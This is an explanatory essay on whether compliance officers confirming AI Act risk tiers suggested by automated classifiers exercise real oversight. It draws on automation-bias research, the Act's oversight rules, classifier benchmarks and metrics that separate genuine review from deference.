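# Do Automated AI Risk Classifiers Turn Human Oversight into a Rubber Stamp?

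## What risk classifiers suggest and what the human reviewer is meant to add

A risk classifier takes a description of a case and suggests a risk tier, which is one of a few ordered categories such as minimal, limited, high or prohibited. The tier determines what someone must then do about the case. Some classifiers apply fixed rules, some compute a statistical score, and some give the description to a language model. Often a person has to confirm the suggestion before it takes effect.

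Suppose a compliance officer has to sort her company's software into the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act. She types a description of a chatbot into a classifier, which suggests "limited risk" and displays a confirm button. A line of small print states that the suggestion is only advice and the final decision is hers. With forty more systems waiting, she presses the button.

She is the reviewer, the person who must confirm or change the suggested tier. Changing it would have been an override, a term that also covers dismissing an alert, as clinicians do many times a day. If she confirmed "limited" because the tool suggested it, and would have done so whether or not it was right, that was deference. But she may have read the description, worked out the tier herself and agreed, and the software's log would look the same in either case.

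A review is a rubber stamp if the reviewer would approve a wrong risk tier about as readily as a right one. A long run of confirmations can't establish this, because it doesn't show what the reviewer would have done if the tool had been wrong. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, a perfect reviewer confirms 95 of its suggestions, and someone who never reads the screen confirms all 100.

The small print is a liability disclaimer in which the tool's supplier states that the output is only advice and that the user is responsible for the decision. The disclaimer could have legal force without making the reviewer check the output any more carefully.

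### Sorting AI systems and sorting people

Classifiers for AI systems already exist. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, a notice from Luxembourg's industry federation, refers members to the European Commission's online Compliance Checker, which helps companies work out whether the Act places duties on them. Such tools classify a product and its use by risk tier, which is a legal category. The reviewer usually works for the company that will bear the cost of a high tier.

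Other classifiers sort people or their situations. Hospitals use clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a patient. Police, prisons and courts use tools that rate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to offend again, or how much danger a crime victim is in. The person classified, not the reviewer, bears the consequences of a wrong tier. A patient with a bleed on the brain may be sent home, or a prisoner may be held in a stricter prison than necessary.

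Nearly everything researchers have measured about human reviewers comes from tools that classify people, not AI systems. Those results should be applied to AI risk classifiers with caution, because classification errors may be harder to detect there. A second scan can often show whether a patient has a brain bleed, but if a company puts a chatbot in the wrong legal category, quite possibly nobody will ever find out.

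### What the reviewer could contribute

The officer might have information the tool lacks. She described the chatbot as answering questions from the public, but she may also know that the recruitment team has started using it to interview job applicants and ranks them on the transcripts. The European Commission lists recruitment tools, such as software that sorts CVs, among the high-risk uses. The right tier is then probably high, and no tool could have worked that out from her description.

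She could also correct the tool when it had the relevant facts but gave the wrong tier. For example, it might return "limited" even though the description mentioned that the system ranks applicants. She could catch this without inside knowledge of the company, but she would need to know the rules well enough to work out the tier herself, and then stick to it while the screen shows a different answer.

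Finally, she can answer for the result. If an authority later asks why the company treated the chatbot as limited risk, it can question someone who had the power to decide otherwise. This contribution takes by far the least effort of the three, because her name goes into the record whether or not she read anything. It is also the only one she still makes if she rubber-stamps the classifier's suggestion.

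Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. Badly designed oversight, they add, makes people responsible without giving them that ability, which creates an illusion of human control. They also distinguish the person who uses a tool from the person who oversees its use. In their hospital example, software marks suspected bleeding on head scans, a radiologist reads the scans and makes the diagnosis, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. The confirm button combines these roles, because the officer classifies the chatbot and is also the only check on the tool that helped her do it.

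Gaube and colleagues treat catching errors as a less demanding aim of oversight than synergy, where person and tool together do better than either alone. A reviewer who corrects ten wrong risk tiers but makes ten right ones wrong has caught errors without making the files more accurate overall.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the tool did not flag. The officer makes an error of commission if she reads "ranks applicants" in a system's description but still confirms the tool's suggested rating of "limited". If she never opens a system's file because the software did not flag it, that is an error of omission.

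The worry began in the aviation industry, which had traced many accidents to human error and responded by automating more of the work of flying, including navigation and fault detection. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, asked whether the new aids were causing errors of their own. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airline-style "glass cockpits" fly scenarios that gave them chances to make such errors. The researchers described automation bias as a mental shortcut in which people rely on the automated cue and skip "vigilant information seeking".

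In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in an experiment with eighty students. The students did a simulated flying task, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on their screens, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

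When the experimenters asked, the students estimated the aid's reliability at around 81 or 82 per cent, when it was actually 94. They followed the aid despite underestimating it, so blind faith doesn't explain their behaviour very well.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. But somebody who had done exactly what the aid prompted would have scored 88. By Skitka's averages, the students caught 5.64 of the aid's twelve failures but responded wrongly to 4.97 of the 88 events it got right, a net gain of about two-thirds of one event in a hundred. The students were undergraduates who had seconds to respond while also operating a joystick, whereas a compliance officer may be able to spend an hour on a file, so the figures should not be applied to her work. They do show that a person can be active throughout,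 catch nearly half of a tool's failures, and still score little better than the tool would have alone.

Experience may not help much. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experimental work, including studies of complacency, the related failure to monitor an automated process. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do for an officer with forty systems in the queue. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it.

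Alert fatigue is declining attention to warnings after many that were irrelevant or false. It leads people to reject output they should accept, whereas automation bias leads them to accept output they should reject. Both are plausibly habits learned from a tool's track record. Users get used to agreeing with a tool that is nearly always right, and to dismissing warnings from one that keeps raising false alarms. Designers therefore cannot easily reduce errors of omission by having the tool flag more cases, because many of the extra flags will be false and reviewers will learn to ignore them.

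The same officer might confirm every "limited" without reading it and dismiss every "possible high risk, please check" because the last twenty were false alarms. Her errors would then all put systems in tiers that are too low. Her employer also has an interest in low tiers, so nobody there is likely to complain. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that duties grow with the tier, which gives companies a reason to seek a low one. They also warn of "risk hacking", where companies adjust the measurable features of a system to escape the high tier.

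### The AI Act's tiers and its rule on oversight

The table outlines the Act's four tiers, with examples from the European Commission and dates from its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Tier | Examples | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited ("unacceptable risk") | Social scoring; scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases; "nudification" apps | A ban | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
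| High | CV sorting; credit scoring; examining visa applications; robot-assisted surgery | Risk assessment, documentation, logging, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine or with AI-made content | 2 August 2026, with a grace period to 2 December 2026 for some older systems that generate content |
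| Minimal | Video games; spam filters | No duties under the Act | – |

The third tier is less settled than it looks in the table. The Council of the EU calls it "limited risk", the Commission now calls it "transparency risk", and Gasiola and colleagues leave it out because legal scholars do not regard it as a distinct level of risk. This matters in practice because a system in this tier can also be high-risk. A chatbot that interviews job applicants must tell them that it is a machine, but it may also be subject to all the high-risk duties. An officer who correctly labels it "limited" and checks no further could miss them.

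The human oversight requirement applies to the high-risk tier. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware that people may trust the output automatically or too much. The article calls this tendency automation bias, but it does not mention alert fatigue.

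Article 14 mostly concerns what a reviewer is able to do. It sets no share of errors that she must catch, and an override button that nobody presses could satisfy much of it. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), doubt that the awareness rule will achieve much. They argue that it puts the burden on providers and so does too little about design and working context as causes of automation bias. They also think a duty about awareness would be hard to enforce.

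Article 14 probably does not apply to the officer's own classifier, since the Commission's list of high-risk uses does not include software that sorts AI systems for a compliance department. She has a decision to confirm because the Act leaves much of the sorting to companies. Gasiola and colleagues explain that even a system on the list can avoid the high-risk tier if the company judges that it poses no significant risk in its actual use.

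As of 5 December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed it to the high-tier dates in the table. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, projects that the whole Act will take effect only in 2028.

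The postponement covers both the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the duties that follow. If the officer wrongly files a banned system under "limited", her company is breaking the law today, whereas the same mistake with a high-risk system can stay in the records for a year before the high-risk duties apply. Systems already on the market when the rules start become subject to those duties only if their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force or court could therefore keep using an older, unmodified risk tool until then without meeting Article 14.

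One duty that affects reviewers already applies, but the July amendments weakened it. Companies that provide or use AI used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they must take measures to support its development. A training session that explains automation bias might well be enough to meet this duty. But the students in Skitka's experiment followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions even though the experimenters had told them it could be wrong.

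## How tools assign a risk tier to an AI system, and where they go wrong

The compliance officer's classifier could have reached "limited risk" by taking her through a questionnaire with a fixed decision tree, or by giving a language model her description of the chatbot along with passages from the AI Act. A decision tree applies the rules mechanically to her answers, so she mainly needs to check those answers, where most wrong tiers start. If the tool uses a language model, she also needs to check how it interpreted the law, because it may do so badly even when her description is accurate.

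### A questionnaire with a fixed decision tree

For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built a questionnaire of this kind and had two legal experts check its logic against the Act. The user goes through these steps.

| Step | What the user has to answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the system, its output or its effect on people reach the EU? Does it meet the Act's definition of an AI system? Does an exclusion apply, such as military or scientific use? | If the Act does not apply, the process ends |
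| Prohibited practices | Does the intended use include anything on the list of bans? | Yes: prohibited |
| Annex I products | Is the system a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law? | Yes: high |
| Annex III uses | Does the system serve a use on the Act's own list, such as recruitment? | Yes: high, unless the exemption applies |
| Article 6(3) exemption | Does the system meet one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task? | Yes: not high, unless it profiles people |
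| Profiling | Does the system evaluate personal aspects of individuals? | Yes: high after all |
| Transparency duties | Does the system interact with people, generate content, recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data? | Yes: limited, possibly on top of high |

The tree classifies a system as minimal risk if no step results in a "yes." It also applies the transparency questions to high-risk systems, so it can give the officer's interviewing chatbot both the high-risk and transparency labels.

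A decision tree always assigns the same tier to the same answers, and a reviewer can trace a surprising result back to the answer that caused it. But the tree doesn't check whether the answers are true, and somebody has to keep its lists up to date. The Commission now counts nine prohibited practices, and a tree that still lists the original eight would not flag a nudification app as prohibited.

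Schnitzer and colleagues tried their questionnaire on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified a real AI project while researchers watched. The other 67 worked alone, and the software logged how long they spent on each question and which help they opened. The help included definitions, worked examples, links to the Act and contact details for an expert.

Definitions and examples were the most popular forms of help. Only six of the 67 (8.96 per cent) opened the expert's contact details, yet the expert contact received the highest rating in the survey afterwards. Schnitzer and colleagues say this is because people who need an expert find one very helpful, while the others don't care much either way. That may be right, but it leaves out people who need an expert and don't realise it.

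The study gives some reason to think such people exist. To answer the question on Annex I products, a user has to know whether any of twenty pieces of EU product law covers the system, and whether that law requires an assessment by an outside body. The Act also defines "safety component" differently from the EU's Machinery Regulation, so an engineer who knows the machinery rules well could apply the wrong definition without noticing. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the Annex I question.

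Several of the observed participants made a different mistake on the question about prohibited practices. They considered how somebody might misuse their system, when the question was about its intended use, and this often led to a wrong tier. Ten of the eleven participants later answered a survey, and five of them felt confident using the tool without assistance.

The study did not test whether participants would accept a wrong tier, so the 8.96 per cent figure is about seeking help, not rubber-stamping. Schnitzer and colleagues do warn that users who are unsure may go ahead with an answer that could be wrong. The tree then turns that guess into a definite tier. Participants liked the tool's text boxes for explaining their answers, although the text did not affect the result. A later reviewer might find these explanations more useful than the tier.

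### How one answer moves a CV-screening tool

Suppose the officer's company also has software that processes job applications. The early questions are easy to answer. The software is an AI system in use in the EU, it does nothing on the list of banned practices, and no product law covers it. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the software is high-risk unless the exemption applies.

Under Article 6(3), software can avoid the high-risk tier if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The officer's software gives each applicant a suitability score, and a recruiter then decides whom to invite. She regards the score as preparation, so she ticks the fourth condition.

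The tier now depends entirely on the profiling question. If she answers "yes", the tool classifies the software as high-risk, with all the duties of that tier. If she answers "no" because she thinks of profiling as something advertisers do, the tool classifies the same software as minimal-risk, with no duties.

The right answer is "yes". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work or reliability. A suitability score clearly fits this description. The officer's earlier answer was also wrong, because under the draft a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case does more than prepare for the decision.

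Small changes to the software would change the answers. The table applies the draft's tests to three versions of the software, assuming that none chats with applicants or writes text.

| What the software does with a CV | Exemption | Profiling | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files it in the folder for the vacancy it names | Applies: narrow procedural task | No | Minimal |
| Flags it if it does not mention a required licence | Arguable | Arguable | Minimal or high |
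| Scores the applicant's suitability | Does not apply | Yes | High |

The top row closely follows an example in the draft guidelines, where software sorts school applications by the grade the pupil has applied for. The middle row is hard to classify. According to the draft, sorting people by simple characteristics such as age or height is not necessarily profiling, and the purpose of the sorting matters. If recruiters set flagged applications aside unread, the flag works much like an assessment. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as taking a broad, functional view of employment uses, which would favour the "high" tier. Two careful reviewers could still disagree, and the decision tree would give each a definite tier without showing that the case was close.

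### What the Commission's guidelines add

The European Commission published the guidelines late, as a draft, on 19 May 2026, and may change the text before adopting a final version. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 February as the original deadline and 23 June as the end of the public consultation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators are likely to follow the Commission. A classifier that follows the draft therefore relies on a good prediction of how regulators will read the law.

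According to the draft, whether a system falls under Annex III depends only on its intended purpose, and having a person in the process does not change that purpose. The supplier of the CV software can't get it out of the high-risk tier by adding a screen on which a recruiter confirms each score. Human involvement may count only as evidence for the exemption, when it helps to show that the software's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

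This rules out probably the most tempting wrong answer in the questionnaire, that the system must be low-risk because a human makes the final decision. The Commission's reasoning also bears on deference, because it treats a specific recommendation as playing "a decisive role" in a decision that a person still has to make. That would be an odd position if reviewers reliably worked out the answer for themselves.

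Under the draft, one of the four exemptions requires more than a person clicking "confirm". Software that compares finished human decisions with past patterns can avoid the high-risk tier only if it does not replace or influence those decisions without "proper human review". The European Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review that considers the software's output together with the material behind the original decision. The software should also provide information about the discrepancy, not just flag it.

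Companies may not split a system to lower its tier. If one module extracts data from CVs, another scores them and an AI agent sends the invitations, the draft treats the combination as a single system. An officer who entered the modules in a questionnaire one at a time could get "minimal" for the extraction module, even if all her answers were accurate. The draft also makes the exemption depend only on the four conditions. Gasiola and colleagues had found no general criteria in the Act for deciding when a listed system poses no significant risk. The Commission says there is no separate risk assessment and that companies must read the conditions narrowly. That makes the exemption easier to program, but the company still judges its own system and may well prefer a low tier.

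Canada's federal government uses a points-based questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which departments complete before they use software to make or support administrative decisions. The tool adds up points for answers about the decision, the people it affects and the data, and converts the total into an impact level from I to IV. The level determines what the department must do, and at the two highest levels a human must make the final decision. One answer usually shifts the total by a few points and changes the level only near a boundary, so a single mistake is less likely to change the result than in a decision tree. But answers about safeguards can reduce the score, so a department can lower its level by describing safeguards it plans to adopt. Under the Commission's draft, by contrast, promising a human reviewer doesn't take a recruitment tool off the list.

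### A language model that retrieves the law

With a language model, the user can skip most of the questions. Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues describe one such classifier for the AI Act in *TAI Scan Tool*. They argue that hand-written rules are error-prone and hard to maintain as the law changes, so they use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to a model along with the question.

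The user first ticks boxes for any prohibited practices or high-risk uses that apply. If any do, the user gets that result and the assessment ends. Otherwise the user picks a role, provider or deployer, and describes four things in free text: the field of application, the type of system, the input data and the intended use. A language model, Mistral Small 3.2, rewrites this as a search query. The software turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the articles of the Act whose numbers are closest. The model then uses those articles and the description to propose a tier, and the user also sees a list of relevant provisions.

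Because of the tick boxes, the model on the public screen receives only systems that the user has already judged not to be high-risk. To be useful there, it would have to catch the high-risk systems that the user missed.

Davvetas and colleagues tested the tool on four scenarios and it got all four tiers right, but four is too few to estimate an error rate. The tool also retrieved a list of articles for each scenario. For a video game character, which is minimal risk, it retrieved Article 14 on human oversight and several other articles that apply only to high-risk systems. For a high-risk infrastructure system, which the researchers entered once as provider and once as deployer, it retrieved many of the same articles but not Article 6, which contains the test for being high-risk. A reviewer who glanced at the list to check the tier would see much the same articles whether the tier was right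 or wrong.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports a larger test of the same retrieval design, using the same model on 339 short scenarios.

| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

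Precision is the share of the systems the model put in a tier that belong there. Recall is the share of the systems belonging in a tier that the model put there. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. For the minimal tier, where the two scores are 0.97 and 0.29, the ordinary average is 0.63 but F1 is 0.45.

These figures imply that the model got about 98 of the 339 scenarios wrong. In about 70 of those errors, it placed a minimal-risk system in a higher tier, mostly "limited". When it suggested "limited", as the officer's classifier did for her chatbot, it was right only about half the time. Her results could be worse, because most of the systems in a typical company are probably minimal-risk. If 30 of her 40 systems were, the model would place around 21 of them too high. She might soon learn to distrust every suggestion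 above "minimal", which is how alert fatigue starts. The model also missed about 10 of the 86 high-risk systems, and these errors matter most.

However, the scores depend on synthetic labels. Davvetas and colleagues had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, write scenarios for each tier, and they labeled each scenario with the tier they had asked for. They checked some of the results themselves and say that legal experts still need to validate them. The instructions for the prohibited tier required every scenario to be a clear violation, so the 0.87 comes largely from easy cases. Some labels are still doubtful. One scenario labeled high-risk describes a system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote, which the researchers concede might be a prohibited practice.

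The researchers defined the limited tier by the Act's transparency duties in Article 50 and its data rules in Article 10, but Article 10 applies to high-risk systems. Each scenario also has only one label, although a system can be both high-risk and limited-risk. The weak scores for the lower tiers may therefore reflect faults in the answer key as well as in the model.

The scores also don't measure what the best classifiers can do now. Mistral Small 3.2 is far weaker than the strongest models available in December 2026, and the researchers told it to answer with a single word. They suggest using larger models and step-by-step reasoning, both of which would very likely help.

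A better model would still depend on the officer's description. If she writes that her recruitment software "helps recruiters organise applications", no model could detect from that phrase that the software produces suitability scores. A good tool would prompt her for more detail. Without that prompt, one vague phrase can cause the same error as the wrong answer on profiling did in the questionnaire, and the error is harder to find afterwards because it can't be traced to a single box.

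### How one accepted answer spreads

Compliance departments often keep their records on platforms that cover several laws and standards. Because many requirements overlap, some platforms copy an answer from one questionnaire to related questions in others. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) examined this copying in CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, two EU-funded platforms they had helped to develop for small companies. The platforms deal with cybersecurity and privacy rules, not AI Act tiers, but a tier could spread through a company's records in a similar way.

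The platform stores links between questions. When a user saves an answer, the software finds every question connected to it, directly or through a chain of links, writes the same answer to all of them and attaches the same evidence. An AI assistant can suggest new links, and each one that somebody accepts extends the reach of later answers. Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of claims that rest on one answer as

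A ≈ 1 + k × (F − 1)

where F is the number of laws and standards the company is working on and k is the average number of linked questions in each of the others. With four frameworks and three links in each, the result is 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. One click then supports ten compliance claims. The researchers describe the formula as an upper bound, since the real number depends on how densely a company's questions are linked, and they did not study how users behave.

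In their worked example, a user says the company's risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities and attaches a report from a scanning tool. The platform copies the "yes" and the report to three more questions, two of them from other frameworks. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four answers are unsupported.

The example has another weakness, which Kekatos and colleagues don't discuss. The last question in the chain is whether the company's products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A company can truthfully say that it assesses vulnerabilities and still sell products that have them. So copying a correct answer can produce a false claim, and a reviewer would not catch it by checking the original answer, however carefully.

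Kekatos and colleagues recommend that the platform ask for separate confirmation when a copied answer would overwrite an existing one or fill in a mandatory question from an optional one. This would at least show the user where the answer is going, but it would also add more confirmations, and people may click through those too.

A wrong risk tier could remove the questions most likely to reveal the mistake. If the officer confirms "minimal" for the recruitment software, a platform that chooses its questions by tier would not ask her about logging, documentation or oversight. The same could happen with the Commission's own tools. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission plans to automate the template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain organisations using high-risk systems will have to complete. An organisation that had wrongly recorded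 its system as minimal would never open the template.

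## How to tell a real review from a rubber stamp

The officer's employer would want to know whether her reviews stop wrong tiers before they spread. Her agreement rate, the share of suggested tiers she confirms, is almost useless as evidence of this on its own, although it is the easiest figure to find because the classifier logs it automatically.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

Let e be the tool's error rate, the share of its suggested tiers that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of those wrong tiers that the reviewer corrects, and let f be the false override rate, the share of the tool's right tiers that she wrongly changes. Assume for now that every correction lands on the right tier. She then makes correct overrides in a share ec of all cases and wrong overrides in a share (1 − e)f, so

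agreement = 1 − [ec + (1 − e)f]

The errors that remain are the wrong tiers she missed and the right tiers she spoiled:

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without her, the error rate would be e. She reduces it only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, that is, if her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones. The table compares the officer with an imaginary bank reviewer who has a better classifier.

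| | The officer | The bank's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's error rate (e) | 10% | 1% |
| Catch rate (c) | 20% | 80% |
| False override rate (f) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Wrong tiers suggested, per 1,000 systems | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong tiers corrected | 20 | 8 |
| Right tiers made wrong | 9 | 5 |
| Agreement | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Final error | 8.9% | 0.7% |

The bank's reviewer catches four errors in five and the officer catches one in five, yet the bank's reviewer has the higher agreement rate. A manager who saw only their logs would suspect the wrong person of rubber-stamping. Agreement figures from police forces and prisons are ambiguous in the same way.

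A rubber stamp can also override some suggestions. Someone who overrides 29 of every 1,000 suggestions at random has the same 97.1 per cent agreement rate as the officer, but c and f are now both 2.9 per cent. The final error rises to about 12.3 per cent, which is worse than using the tool alone. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove that for yes-or-no decisions, if people can't distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones and the tool is better than chance, their expected accuracy is never higher than the tool's.

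In an example from the same paper, a tool is right in seven cases out of ten and a person accepts seven of its recommendations. The final accuracy is 100 per cent if the person overrides the three wrong recommendations, but 40 per cent if they override three right ones.

The agreement rate becomes informative once somebody knows the tool's error rate. The range of possible final error rates is narrower when the tool is good and overrides are rare. If the officer's tool is right 90 per cent of the time and the officer confirms 97.1 per cent of its suggestions, the final error rate must lie between 7.1 and 12.9 per cent, and at least 7.1 per cent of all cases must be errors that the officer confirmed. A reviewer who overrides more than twice as often as the tool errs is certain to make the results worse.

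Review also gets harder to justify as tools improve. It is useful only when c/f > (1 − e)/e, where c is the catch rate, f is the false override rate and e is the tool's error rate. The catch rate must be more than 9 times the false override rate if the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and more than 99 times if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the officer moved to the bank and kept her present rates, the final error there would be 1.8 per cent, nearly double that of the bank's classifier alone. In practice her rates would probably change, since people tend to override good tools less.

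With four tiers, some corrections will also be wrong. If the officer changes "minimal" to "limited" when the correct tier is "high", the log records an override but the tier is still wrong.

This is hard to measure with so few cases. A classifier with a 10 per cent error rate would get about four of the officer's forty systems wrong. If she catches 20 per cent of errors on average, she would still miss all four about 41 per cent of the time. A reviewer can also look good by luck. In the ten-case example, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who accepted seven recommendations at random would still outperform the tool 18.3 per cent of the time.

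### When a low tier does more harm than a high one

The formulas treat all errors alike. But a tier that is too low can leave job applicants without the Act's protections, while one that is too high mostly creates unnecessary work for the company. Suppose a tier that is too low does ten times as much harm as one that is too high, and that 30 of the 100 wrong tiers suggested to the officer are too low and 70 too high. The table shows what happens if all 29 of her overrides raise the tier, or if they all lower it.

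| | Too low | Too high | Total errors | Harm (10 × too low + too high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 30 | 70 | 100 | 370 |
| Officer only lowers tiers | 39 | 50 | 89 | 440 |
| Officer only raises tiers | 10 | 79 | 89 | 179 |

Her agreement rate and final error are the same in both cases, but lowering tiers increases the total harm and raising them halves it. The figure of ten is invented, and the company and the applicants would probably choose different ones. In this example, though, lowering tiers does net harm if a tier set too low is more than about 2.2 times as bad as one set too high. An employer who doesn't know which tiers were right can at least check the log to see whether overrides raise or lower them.

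Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also weigh mistakes by their consequences. They separate two faults that a low catch rate doesn't distinguish. A reviewer may follow the tool too often, or she may follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. They calculate the best score an ideal reasoner could get while following the tool exactly as often as the reviewer did. The gap between that score and the best possible one is the loss from following the tool too much or too little. The rest of her shortfall comes from choosing the wrong cases. Telling the reviewer how accurate her classifier is might fix the first fault, but for the second she needs better information about each system, or more reason to look at it.

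Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, in which a person has to pick out a faint signal from noise. In those terms, c is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. A manager who simply tells the officer to override more will probably raise both.

### Answering before and after seeing the advice

Researchers separate deference from independent agreement by asking people to answer alone, showing them the advice and then asking again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) did this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They excluded cases where the first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell what the person relied on in those cases, and calculated two rates from the rest.

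- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person started wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person started right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw the advice without an explanation switched to right advice in 29.6 per cent of the cases where it would have corrected them (relative AI reliance). They kept their own right answer in 71.9 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong (relative self-reliance), which means they switched to wrong advice in the other 28.1 per cent. Participants mostly kept their first answer, and the quality of the advice made hardly any difference. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9 per cent as a sign that people could recognise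 wrong advice to a high degree, but the similar rates of switching suggest otherwise. Average accuracy was 55.5 per cent before participants saw the advice and 53.9 per cent afterwards. The task was very hard, so this doesn't show that a compliance officer would do as badly, but it does show that a high rate of resistance can be misleading by itself.

Another group saw the words that had influenced the AI's prediction. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9 per cent, and their relative self-reliance was about the same. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), however, explanations that included examples made people more likely to follow right advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. An overall score can hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage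 points, depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of trials without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Relative self-reliance, unlike the catch rate, leaves out the errors the reviewer would have made anyway. Suppose the officer, working alone, finds the right tier for half of the systems her classifier gets wrong, and keeps her answer 72 per cent of the time after seeing the classifier's. If she never corrects her own errors, her catch rate is about 36 per cent. Of the 64 per cent she misses, 50 percentage points come from not knowing the answer and 14 from deferring to the classifier. Warning her about automation bias could reduce only the errors that come from deference.

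For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first answer towards the advice. If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, hears "600" and changes the guess to 500, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used such a task with 400 people and found that the measured amount of reliance depended heavily on the cut-off for what counted as relying. People met the cut-off in 79.7 per cent of trials if any real movement towards the advice counted, but in only 32.7 per cent if they had to adopt it almost entirely. The measure is also unstable when the first answer is close to the advice. One participant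 went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3.

The weight of advice would suit a points score like the one behind Canada's impact levels, but it is less useful for tiers, because a reviewer choosing between "minimal" and "limited" has no halfway point to move to. It also doesn't depend on whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same criticism of agreement rates and of switch rates, which measure how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice.

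Schemmer and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used the answer-first method and 20 used lay participants. The results are therefore limited evidence about professional reviewers with a confirm button. Answering first makes people think about the case before the tool can influence them, which may reduce deference, but it may also make them cling to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues accept both points and call their measure an approximation of real behaviour.

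### When nobody knows the right tier

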